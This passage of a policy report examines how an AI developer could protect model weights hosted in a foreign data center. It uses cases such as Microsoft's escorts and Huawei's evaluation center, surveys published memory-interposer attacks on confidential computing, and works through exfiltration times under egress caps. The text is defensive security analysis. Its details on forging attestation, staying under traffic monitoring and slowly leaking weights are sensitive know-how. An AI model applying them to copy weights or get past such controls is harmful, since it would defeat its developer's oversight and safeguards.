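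An engineer in China would pick up a maintenance request and meet an escort on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort then pasted them into the government's system. One staffing company, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges with engineers in China every month. Some of the data on these systems directly supported military operations.

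Insight Global advertised the escort job in January 2025, starting at $18 an hour, or about $37,000 a year. Applicants needed a secret clearance, but some technical skills were listed as "nice to have." Many escorts had obtained their clearance in the military.

An attentive escort could keep an engineer from looking at passwords or customer data, but most escorts could not tell whether a command did what the engineer said it did. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, gave the example of a script called "fix_servers.sh" that did something malicious. He said the escort would have no idea, although the session would leave "a recording and a witness." A working escort thought that someone would certainly catch such an attack, but perhaps only after it had done damage.

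Federal guidelines for maintenance work in restricted offices already called for escorts who were cleared and technically qualified. Microsoft also used cleared escorts but required less technical skill. Pentagon officials had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to do the maintenance directly. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with them, told ProPublica that this would have made the cloud prohibitively expensive, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance."

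Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that an internal process called Lockbox reviewed requests for safety. It also mentioned automated code reviews. These safeguards may have caught problems that the escorts missed, but Microsoft would not explain how Lockbox worked.

A Microsoft cybersecurity strategist opposed using digital escorts before the practice began, and a project manager at Lockheed Martin, which recruited the first escorts, doubted that the low pay would attract the right people. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline. An inspector general's office took sworn statements from him and three others, then closed the case and referred the matter to management. Nothing changed until ProPublica published its story a year later,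 about nine years after the practice began. Before publication, a spokesman for the Pentagon's IT agency asked more than three dozen colleagues about digital escorts on the reporters' behalf and found no one who knew of them.

Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the practice and that the government had approved it. ProPublica later obtained the security plan that the company submitted in February 2025. Two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, the plan says that screened staff escort "non-screened personnel," but it does not mention that the unscreened people could be foreigners in China. Microsoft had chosen and paid Kratos, the outside firm that assessed its compliance. Kratos strongly denied that this affected its judgment.

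Within three days of the story's publication, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department work. It soon indicated that it would do the same for other departments, after ProPublica found a similar arrangement at parts of Justice, Treasury and Commerce. Amazon and Oracle said they used no staff in China for federal work, and Google said it had no escort program. The Pentagon sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had planted anything in the code, but it will not say whether it found anything.

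In September 2025 the Pentagon issued new rules for cloud contractors. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system they give access to, and the logs must record every command, who took part and which country they came from. In December a new law barred anyone in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud. Engineers in other countries may still be able to work under escort.

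A developer hosting its model in the Gulf could easily end up with a similar arrangement. The local engineers would know the machines, but the American custodian might not, because good engineers with clearances are expensive. A cheaper remedy might be to give the custodian a short list of approved commands and have a specialist in the United States review any others before they run. This review would slow some repairs, and during a serious outage the operator would press the custodian to skip it.

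### Assurance: the Huawei evaluation center

In November 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecom manufacturer, opened a center in Banbury, near Oxford, to examine the security of equipment it sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned and funded the center, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products the staff would examine. Unlike the escorts, the staff were experts. They numbered about 40 in the later years and needed the same level of vetting as British intelligence officers.

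In 2014 the government added an oversight board, which met quarterly. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from the government and the phone industry. Each year Ernst & Young audited whether the center could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. This was a much stronger design than a typical American proxy board, because the directors could rely on several dozen full-time specialists.

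The *2016 Annual Report* of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board concluded that the center's work gave sufficient assurance that any risks to national security were under control. The *Annual Report 2018* said the board could offer only "limited assurance." The table draws on that report and on the board's *Annual Report 2019*, *Annual Report 2020* and *Annual Report 2021*, each of which covers the center's work in the previous calendar year.

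| Report | Products evaluated | What the board found |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | Huawei could not reliably rebuild its own software from the source code |
| 2019 | 39 | Several hundred flaws and other issues, and no material progress on the previous year's problems |
| 2020 | 42 | Significantly more flaws than the year before, some of them critical |
| 2021 | 24 | Huawei had fixed the reported flaws, but the quality of its engineering had not improved overall |

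The number of products fell in 2020 because the staff could do their most sensitive work only inside the building, and the pandemic kept many of them at home.

The board reported many defects but could give only limited assurance, because the center inspected Huawei's source code while the phone networks ran binaries. Source code is the text that programmers write, and a build process turns it into a binary, the file that a machine runs. The center therefore needed to confirm that the binaries in British networks came from the source code it had read. The obvious test is to rebuild the software from that source code and compare the result with the file that Huawei shipped.

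The center tried to reproduce Huawei's software builds but found the process too messy to repeat. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of the tools were obsolete or gave different results from the same input. The inspectors could therefore have spent months studying a program slightly different from the one running on the networks. By the end of 2019 they had matched eight builds, each as a special project.

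A match proves only that the inspectors have the right code, which may still have many security flaws. Huawei also supplied many versions of the same product, and in 2019 the center had to analyze five versions of a single 5G base station for four phone companies. With so much badly organized code, each flaw the staff found made it more likely that they had missed others.

The arrangement did give Britain some advantages. In 2019 the center discovered a flaw of national significance and delayed giving Huawei the full details until British network operators had assessed the danger and protected their networks. The vetting also seems to have worked. Three recruits in 2017 and another in 2018 failed their final clearance after starting work, but colleagues had escorted them until then.

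Fixing problems took much longer than finding them. The NCSC found that many circuit boards depended on an old operating system whose maker was about to stop supporting it. Huawei had not spotted the problem itself, and 18 months passed before anyone began fixing the networks. Only 17% of the affected boards had an update or replacement by the end of 2019. A year later, a quarter of the original boards were still in use and waiting for one.

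In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei (2019) responded that the board's findings confirmed that its equipment had no back doors. The board had made the narrower claim that the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference, which leaves open whether someone had hidden a back door that the center missed. Huawei also argued that finding the defects was a sign that the system worked, and the board agreed.

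American sanctions then undermined the arrangement. Huawei owned the center, so the sanctions applied to it too, and the British inspectors had trouble buying testing tools until Huawei moved the center into a separate company. Huawei also had to redesign its products without American components, and the NCSC doubted that it could properly assess the new ones. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

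Even if an AI developer inspected every line of the software that an operator in the Gulf plans to use, it would face the same problem of verifying that the servers were running that software, both now and after every update. Through attestation, a chip can sign a statement of which software it has loaded, but the developer still has to trust a chip in a building that someone else controls.

### Independence: TikTok and Oracle

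TikTok, the video app, belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance and held data on well over 100 million Americans. To avoid a ban or a forced sale, TikTok offered CFIUS a plan called Project Texas. According to Fortune (2026), the plan was mainly for TikTok to store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let American officials examine its code. The software company Oracle would host the data and help with the inspections. TikTok put much of the plan into practice without waiting for the government to agree, and said it spent $1.5 billion on it.

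Information kept crossing the boundary while TikTok was building it. In June 2022, BuzzFeed News reported on leaked recordings of more than 80 internal meetings, in which employees said engineers in China had repeatedly opened American users' data. The recordings dated from September 2021 to January 2022, five to nine months before the public found out. The day the report came out, TikTok announced that it was now routing all its American traffic through Oracle's servers.

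That December, after an internal investigation, ByteDance admitted that some of its employees had improperly obtained the data of American journalists while trying to find out who was leaking to them. It fired the four people responsible. The admission came after Forbes had reported a plan to track particular Americans through the app. In January 2024, when Project Texas had been running for over a year, the Wall Street Journal reported that managers sometimes told staff to share American data with ByteDance colleagues outside the official channels. TikTok has consistently denied giving Americans' data to the Chinese government, and none of these reports showed that it had.

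Oracle controlled the servers, but the people who used the data still had colleagues, managers and careers at ByteDance. A worker who gets a request from a boss in Beijing is likely to help, and a storage provider can do little to stop an authorized user from passing data on. Oracle also had to inspect the code. The Justice Department told a court in 2024 that there were about two billion lines of it and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. TikTok would have changed much of the code in that time.

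In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or leave the US market. After several delays, a joint venture took over the American app on January 22, 2026. According to a memo described by Fortune (2025), Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold another 30.1%, which brings their combined share with ByteDance to half. Americans hold most of the board's seven seats.

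According to the announcement published by Silver Lake, the venture has authority over content moderation. It is also to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data inside Oracle's cloud and continually review the source code with Oracle's help. This arrangement offers more independence than Project Texas did, because the staff no longer work for a company that ByteDance controls. But Oracle, previously an outside contractor, now owns a stake in the business it inspects, and would lose money if it found something bad enough to shut the app down.

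Outsiders cannot judge whether the new boundary is better than the old one because the parties have not published the full terms. PolitiFact points out that the law does not require them to. The British board, by contrast, which included a Huawei executive, published its criticisms of Huawei every year.

For hosted weights, the closest parallel is an operator whose local staff answer to two employers. An engineer who works for an American-approved subsidiary but expects to return to the parent company in a few years may serve the parent's interests without being ordered to. A developer could ask the operator to hire and promote staff separately from the parent and to ban transfers back to it for some years. The developer should also be wary of letting an inspector take shares in the operator.

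### Control of keys: Apple in China and Microsoft in Germany

Encryption protects stored data only from people who cannot get the key. Two American companies put cloud services under a local custodian at about the same time, with almost opposite results.

China began requiring foreign companies to store Chinese customers' data inside the country. According to MacRumors (2018), Apple said it had argued unsuccessfully against applying the rule to iCloud, its online storage service. On February 28, 2018, Apple moved its Chinese users' accounts to servers run by Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD). China Digital Times notes that the government of Guizhou Province owns GCBD. Apple also moved the accounts' encryption keys to China, having previously kept them abroad.

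Apple announced the move, but the details emerged only three years later, in May 2021. *A Hard Bargain for Apple in China* (Nicas, Zhong and Wakabayashi, 2021), a New York Times investigation, drew on internal documents and interviews with 17 current and former Apple employees. It reported that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers and that the encryption keys were in the same data centers as the data they protected. China had also refused to allow the encryption technology that Apple used elsewhere, so Apple had abandoned it there.

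Apple replied that it retained control of the keys and protected them with its most advanced hardware. It may have had control in the sense that only its software could use the keys. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told the Times that no company should let an intelligence service get physical control of its hardware.

Apple had changed its terms to make GCBD the legal owner of the customers' data, so the Chinese government could obtain the data through a formal demand to GCBD and may not have needed to attack the hardware. According to Apple's own statistics, it gave Chinese authorities no iCloud content in the three years before the data law took effect, and handed over content in nine cases in the three years after.

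Apple's engineers cut the Chinese servers off from the rest of its network so that a break-in there could not spread to users elsewhere, according to documents described by 9to5Mac (2021). An AI developer should do the same to keep an intruder in one foreign data center from reaching its other models, though this would not protect the model already there.

After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, many of Microsoft's German customers feared that the US government could order the company to hand over their files. In 2015 Microsoft announced a separate German cloud in two data centers, in Magdeburg and Frankfurt. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, would be the "data trustee" and control all access to customer data.

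Customers signed an additional contract with T-Systems. Deutsche Telekom said that under this contract Microsoft could not access their data unless T-Systems or the customer allowed it. T-Systems would supervise any such access under German law, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Bringing Cloud Services to Germany Using Data Trustee Model*. An American court could still order Microsoft to produce a customer's files, but Microsoft could reply that it had no means of getting them.

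Microsoft's German cloud service, which used a data trustee, opened in September 2016, and no breach by the trustee is publicly known. Two years later Microsoft stopped accepting new customers, as MSPoweruser reported in *Microsoft is discontinuing the German data trustee model*. Microsoft said that customers' needs had changed and that the service's isolation limited the flexibility and consistency it could offer them. The service also cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and received new features late. Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany* urged customers to move to the company's new German data centers, which offered more functions. Cherry (2018) reported in *Microsoft to Control Future Data Centers in Germany* that the new centers would have no trustee. The original service closed in October 2021.

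Customers apparently liked the idea of a trustee but were less willing to pay for one. An isolated AI data center would have the same commercial problem, and probably a worse one, because developers replace their models every few months and customers notice when they are using an old model.

In both Germany and China, a local company had custody of the American firm's customer data. The German trustee was useful because customers feared a foreign government, that of the United States. In China, the government that users had most reason to fear owned the custodian. A German-style trustee in Abu Dhabi would protect customers' data from the US government, which some customers might well want. It would give an American developer very little protection from Abu Dhabi's government, which could send its orders to the trustee instead of the developer.

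### Loyalty: Project Raven

A home state might send its own cleared citizens instead of using local custodians. Most of them would presumably serve honestly, but some former American intelligence staff have already worked for the host's side in Abu Dhabi.

In January 2019 Reuters reported that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had worked for Project Raven, a secret unit that hacked phones and computers for the government of the United Arab Emirates. Its targets included militants but also journalists and human rights activists. An American contractor, CyberPoint, ran the unit at first, under a State Department license to help the Emirates with cybersecurity. Around the start of 2016 the Emirates moved the work to a local company, DarkMatter. The Americans could join DarkMatter or go home, and several joined.

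Lori Stroud, a former NSA analyst, was one of them. She told Reuters that in 2017 she discovered the unit was also targeting Americans. When she raised this with her manager, the company put her on leave and took her passport and phones. She contacted the FBI after the company let her leave the country two months later. DarkMatter said in 2019 that it had only ever done defensive work.

In September 2021 three of the former managers settled with the Justice Department, which had accused them of breaking export control and computer fraud laws between 2016 and 2019. They agreed to pay a total of $1.685 million and accepted a lifetime ban on American security clearances. According to prosecutors, the men had been told several times that they needed a license for the work but continued without one. They had also overseen the development of tools that could break into a phone without the owner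 clicking on anything. The department agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men complied with the settlement.

An insider publicly exposed the work at DarkMatter about three years after it began, and the case took more than five years to end. The American government's licensing system was supposed to track such work, but the license belonged to CyberPoint, which the men had left.

None of these people was guarding an asset for the United States, so no custodian betrayed his post, but the case does show a limit of relying on clearances for hosting. A clearance is a judgment about someone's past, made while he worked for an American employer, and his next employer may be the host state. A developer could limit this risk by barring its custodians from working for the operator or the host government for several years afterwards, although it could enforce the ban only against people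 who eventually return home.

Project Raven also shows how a change of ownership can weaken safeguards. Its American staff did similar work for the same client before and after the transfer, but the new company had no American owner who could be held to the terms of a license. If an operator in the Gulf changed hands, its engineers might keep their passes and passwords even though the commitments under which they received them had lapsed. A hosting contract should therefore let the developer cut off access and erase the weights as soon as anyone announces a sale.

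### What the better arrangements had in common

The British center has the best record of finding problems. It had skilled staff, and it reported flaws to the NCSC and the affected phone networks at the same time as to Huawei. The state chose what the center examined, and the public could read the results. The German trustee has the best record of keeping data away from the party customers were worried about, mostly because it controlled access and was outside that party's jurisdiction.

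The assigned monitors exposed the problem in only one case, Huawei's. Journalists, each time with help from insiders, exposed the escorts, TikTok's leaks, the details of Apple's arrangement and Project Raven. Employees often know about a weakness years before anyone acts on it. Schiller used the Pentagon's hotline, but the office that received his complaint decided the subject was outside its remit. For hosted weights, complaints should go to someone with the power to suspend the arrangement. A local engineer in the Gulf would also need a way to complain without his own government finding out, which may be impossible.

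Six cases cannot show which of these features matter most. They differ in country, purpose, budget and adversary, so almost any feature would seem to be linked to success. Most of them, like the weapons and equipment cases, are also known because something went wrong.

The evidence that some of these arrangements had better results than others is also weak. Nobody outside the government knows whether a Chinese engineer ever misused an escort's access, so the arrangement that looks worst may have lost no data. The German cloud was short-lived and had few customers, and may never have faced a serious attempt to get around the trustee. The British center found hundreds of flaws a year, but the NCSC could say only that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody had exploited the latest set in Britain.

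Even so, a single misleadingly named script shows why a clearance cannot replace technical knowledge. The comparison between Apple and Microsoft is stronger than the rest because the two arrangements were so similar in form. It suggests that a developer should keep its keys out of the host state's reach. This is easy for a backup copy of a model but much harder for one in use, because a model running in Abu Dhabi needs a working key there.

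## Laboratory attacks: whether hardware can protect weights from whoever holds the building

Many of the intermediaries in those cases failed for human reasons, such as an untrained escort or a boss in Beijing. Confidential computing relies much less on people. The developer releases its key to a chip in the data center, which is supposed to keep the key and the weights secret even from the operator who owns the machine.

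### How a chip can hold the key

The developer first sends the weights to Abu Dhabi as an encrypted file and keeps the key on a server in the United States.

To run the model, a machine in Abu Dhabi starts a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. The operator's software manages the hardware but has no key to that memory. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software inside the virtual machine and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. This signed statement is the attestation. The developer's server at home checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one for the software the developer approved. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the server sends the decryption key for the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory, and the virtual machine decrypts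 the weights there.

Large models run on GPUs, so these need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, the GPU signs its own attestation and the hardware encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs and among the GPUs. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the older H100 protects data on the way from the processor, but not in the GPU's own memory or on the fast links between GPUs.

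Confidential computing works well against disk theft, because a stolen disk holds only the encrypted file. An administrator who looks into the server's memory sees scrambled data, and so does a hacker using the administrator's account. Confidential computing doesn't slow a model much unless a lot of data has to move between the processor and the GPU. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each backed the technique. It is attractive partly because a company could use it to run a private model on machines it does not own.

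The developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator. Gekker and colleagues warn that even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. The developer can't check all of these components remotely. For example, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that customers using Nvidia's B300 systems cannot yet get proof of which software controls the switches between the GPUs.

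Attestation also shows what a machine is running, but not where it is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could silently divert a customer's connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The research tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A developer could therefore unknowingly send its key to a machine outside the locked hall.

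### Four attacks on encrypted memory

The most important assumption for a data center abroad is that nobody tampers with the hardware. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers published four attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a server's processor and its memory. Intel calls its versions of protected memory SGX and TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Current servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

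The table draws on an account by KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM; SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026); and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

| Attack | Disclosed | Systems attacked | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
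| WireTap | 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Theft of a key used for attestation |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Theft of an Intel attestation key, and of signing keys from a protected AMD machine |
| DDRop | 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Access to protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX, and interference with protected AMD machines |

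Battering RAM came after BadRAM, an attack the same team published in 2024. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM with software updates, but Battering RAM worked despite them. KU Leuven says the new attack leaves no trace, and suggests maintenance staff or a government surveillance program as possible attackers.

WireTap and TEE.fail are more worrying for a developer, because whoever has an attestation key can sign false statements about what a machine is running. The developer's server would check the signature, find nothing wrong and send the attacker the key to the weights. In TEE.fail, the Intel machine from which the key was extracted had the latest security updates. Earlier research had estimated that this kind of equipment cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand parts. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as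 a three-minute attack, although the attacker must also control the server's operating system. In a foreign data center, the operator may well control it already.

DDRop is harder to notice than TEE.fail because it runs at the memory's full speed, while the earlier equipment had to slow the memory down. On Intel TDX, the researchers copied a protected machine's memory and then restored its original state, so the machine showed no sign of tampering, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). They also got a backdoored machine to pass attestation as a trusted one. A stricter optional mode of TDX would have prevented the copying but not the false attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement among the ways an attacker might reach the hardware.

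The manufacturers mostly answered that their guarantees do not cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) said this about Battering RAM and WireTap and did not plan to list them as official vulnerabilities. It noted, however, that an optional integrity mode on newer processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel repeated its position in *TEE.fail* (2025), a few weeks after Battering RAM was published. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to a physical attack reported by a group that included Leuven researchers. The DDRop team also told both companies about its attack before publishing.

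This is a reasonable answer for an ordinary cloud customer, who relies on the cloud company's guards to keep intruders away from the servers. It is much less helpful to a developer worried about the people who employ the guards. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article about the 2025 attacks, criticizes the "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" of companies that use these protections.

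Better chips could close these gaps, but probably not soon. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. An older version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, about 1/2,000 the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. Intel weakened the encryption so that SGX could protect up to a terabyte on servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

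### Whether the GPUs were affected

None of the four attacks took data directly from a GPU. An interposer needs a memory socket, and an AI GPU has its memory built into the same package as the processor.

But an attacker may not need to break into the GPU. Chuang and colleagues passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and ran AI software without protection while appearing to have it. A developer fooled this way would release its key, and the attacker could decrypt all the weights. Blackwell's stronger encryption would not prevent this, because the weights would never have to reach a Blackwell chip.

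A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by analyzing patterns in encrypted memory.

### Attacks that need only software

Some recent attacks on AMD processors work without opening the server. *Mior* (2026) showed that an operator who controls a server's software can read and change a protected machine's memory, or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* recovered protected data from inside the processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root secret behind attestation from a processor in AMD's older EPYC Milan line.

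Manufacturers generally accept responsibility for software attacks and can often fix them. Attestation then lets the developer withhold its key from a machine without the latest update. The Milan attack shows why this may not be enough. If someone extracted the root secret before the update, the machine could presumably still prove it was up to date, and the attacker could still forge its signature.

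Updates also take time. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and that some fixes were not yet available. A developer with a model in Abu Dhabi would have to decide whether to shut it down until the fixes arrived. A shutdown would draw complaints from customers, who wouldn't see the risk of leaving the model running.

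### From the laboratory to a guarded hall

A successful laboratory attack is weak evidence of how often thieves would succeed at a well-run site. Researchers own the server, choose its software, can ruin as many parts as they like and have no guards to avoid. A thief in a guarded hall has to find the right machine, open it in front of cameras and control its software. Fitting an interposer normally means shutting the server down, which erases the decrypted weights from memory and looks to the developer like an outage.

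DDRop is much more relevant to a hostile host state. The state could buy the same model of server, practice for months, and order the guards to let its technicians in. The DDRop team has published its designs, and the $159 cost would not deter any government. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that someone can install their device in minutes and do the rest through software, so the technicians would not need long in the data hall.

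The developer can make this harder by treating every unexplained shutdown as possible tampering and withholding the key until its own staff have opened and checked the server. Its staff would also need to inspect new servers, since someone could add an interposer during shipping. Machines fail often in a large data center, so the developer would need to keep trusted technicians and plenty of spare servers on site.

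A successful attack shows that hardware is vulnerable, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that it is secure. Before TEE.fail, nobody had published an interposer attack on DDR5, and some companies argued that such attacks were practical only in a well-equipped laboratory. Anyone who concluded from the lack of published attacks that DDR5 was safe would have been proved wrong within months. Intelligence agencies may have developed such an attack earlier, and they would not have published it.

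The same caution applies to Nvidia's GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of their security, describes the protection as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. That may slow attackers, but it also means fewer outsiders have looked for flaws. It would be more reassuring if a well-funded team had spent a year attacking the GPUs with full access to the designs and failed.

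Hardware locks also tend to do badly against an owner with plenty of time. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) describes how Krohn's team regained full use of the computing power and memory that Nvidia had restricted on the CMP 170HX, a card for mining cryptocurrency. The case shows what hobbyists can do with a chip they are free to take apart, and a host state would have far more money and many more chips. It doesn't show that Nvidia's protection for AI models is weak, because the restrictions were not confidential computing.

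### Approved machines and sealed boxes

Chuang and colleagues report that some services have started to check that a machine is in a secure location, or to accept only processors on an approved list. These checks would stop someone from using a forged attestation on a machine elsewhere, but would not stop a host state from attacking an approved processor in its own territory. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organizations vouch for the machines they control. This would help if the organization controls the data hall, but it again requires a trusted custodian, which confidential computing was supposed to make less necessary.

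A more ambitious approach is to seal the hardware. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, but a person has to check it. A tamper-responding enclosure detects tampering and erases the secrets inside. The second kind is much better for hosted weights, because by the time someone notices a broken seal, the weights may already have been stolen. False alarms would be tolerable because the developer has other copies of the model.

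Sealed modules for storing cryptographic keys already exist, but they contain fairly simple chips. Gekker and colleagues describe a secure weight module that would enclose what amounts to a full GPU. It would store the weights and do all the computing inside the sealed boundary. Outside users could send it requests and receive answers but could not run other software on it. The current American standard for sealed modules, FIPS 140-3, was not written with the most capable states in mind. Leading firms estimate that resistance to such attackers will take 18 months to four years to develop, which would mean late 2027 to 2030. The complete module is probably several years from production, so data centers that open in the next year or two will have to operate without it.

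*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general device, in which an AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. A developer could restrict its model to approved devices, including ones in countries it does not fully trust. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but say early ones may have to compromise on security. An early version might be enough to stop a corrupt technician, but a developer should be slow to rely on one against a government.

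Even with a perfect enclosure, the model's answers would still leave the building. Someone who collects enough of them can train another model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. Gekker and colleagues regard this as an open problem for many uses of AI. The imitation may be worse than the original, but making it doesn't require breaking any hardware.

### Taking the key back

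A developer can also release its key for a limited time. Suppose the approved software erases the key and the decrypted weights unless the developer renews its permission every 30 minutes. If soldiers seize the building at noon and cut its outside connections, the model stops by 12:30. Unlike the coded lock on a nuclear bomb, this one is open whenever the model is in use, so much of the protection comes from the time limit.

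Restarting after a false alarm or a network failure would be fairly quick. The encrypted file would still be in the data center, so the developer would only need to send a new key, typically 32 bytes long.

Soldiers who kept the machines running could use the model until the permission expired. To copy the weights, they would have to defeat the protected memory. If they shut a server down to fit an interposer, they would lose the decrypted weights and need a new key from the developer, who would probably know about the seizure by then. Government laboratories may have unpublished ways to attack a running machine, which is a reason to keep the permission's time limit short.

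Quiet tampering is therefore more dangerous than an open seizure. If a technician fitted an interposer during routine maintenance and the developer then released its key as usual, the host state could have the weights weeks before it seized the building. Withdrawing the key when the seizure began would stop the developer's own service but leave the stolen copy working. A compromised machine might also fail to erase its key when instructed.

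The power to withdraw a key is also politically awkward. A government that has spent billions on a data center will not want a foreign company, or that company's government, to be able to switch off its AI in half an hour. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading AI developer could reassure another state by giving it irrevocable access to a model on sealed hardware. That might be sensible if the hardware could withstand attacks by the state's own engineers. With current servers, a developer that gave up the power to withdraw its key would lose one of its few defenses against an open seizure. A better compromise might be for the developer to promise several months' notice before ending the service over a commercial or diplomatic dispute, while keeping the automatic cutoff for tampering and lost contact.

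## Tests and calculations on noticing that weights have been copied

Copying a model's weights doesn't change the number of files the owner has, so the owner has to look for side effects such as extra traffic, odd word choices in the model's answers, or a new product that behaves suspiciously like the model.

The value of noticing a copy depends on when it is noticed. A control that blocks the copy, or slows it until the model is obsolete, prevents the theft. An alarm during the copying lets the developer withdraw its key before the thief has the whole file. Evidence found later can't prevent the theft, though it can justify sanctions. A monthly review of the logs would come too late to stop a 13-minute copy but could catch one that takes three years, so slowing the thief down makes every other check more useful.

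### Egress limits

A data center that serves only text can operate with a much lower cap on outgoing data than its cables would allow. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service that sends out one terabyte of text a day in two-kilobyte messages. Those 500 million messages take only about 93 megabits per second on average, or less than 1% of a 10-gigabit line. A cap of 100 megabits per second would lengthen the 13-minute theft to about 22 hours.

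A thief who filled the whole line for 22 hours would cut off the customers, who would complain. A patient thief would hide the weights in a small share of the normal traffic. The number of days needed would then be the size of the file divided by the amount hidden each day. If normal traffic is one terabyte a day and the thief hides data in 0.1% of it, one gigabyte gets out each day, and a one-terabyte model takes 1,000 days.

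| What the thief sends | Hiding 1 GB a day | Hiding 5 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy, 223 GB | 223 days | 45 days |
| One-terabyte model | 1,000 days | 200 days |
| Five-terabyte model | 5,000 days | 1,000 days |

The compressed copy is the size of Unsloth's smallest version of Mistral Large 4. Compression cuts the wait from almost three years to a little over seven months. The thief would have to compress the weights inside the data center, which takes some computing. Compression also lowers the model's quality, but most buyers of a stolen model would probably accept that.

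Whether the theft succeeds also depends on how long the model stays in the building. If the developer replaces it every six months and erases the old one, a thief who needs 223 days runs out of time and has to start again, because the new model has different weights. If customers keep an older model running for three years, the thief has time to copy even the uncompressed weights. By then the model may be worth little commercially, though a copy without safeguards could still be dangerous.

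These times assume a single leak. Rinberg and colleagues warn of a thief who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server could leak one gigabyte a day unnoticed, 1,000 servers would leak the whole terabyte in a day. The servers could be in different countries, because every copy of the model has the same weights. The developer therefore has to add up unexplained traffic across all its sites.

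A cap can also apply to a small group of chips instead of the whole building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest capping groups of, say, 128 chips so that text could get through but the group couldn't join a large training run. They designed the cap for checking treaties and think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. It would also slow down a thief who had compromised the group.

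All these caps work only on the cables they cover. Someone in the building can run another cable or plug in a storage drive, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as the firm that provides its computers. That is true of egress limits, which should slow a hacker in another country, and probably a corrupt administrator without physical access to the hardware, but an operator who owns the wiring can bypass them.

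### What Anthropic has said about its limits

In May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which limit how fast data can leave its systems. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. The work also had the benefit of making staff find out what data was leaving the company's systems.

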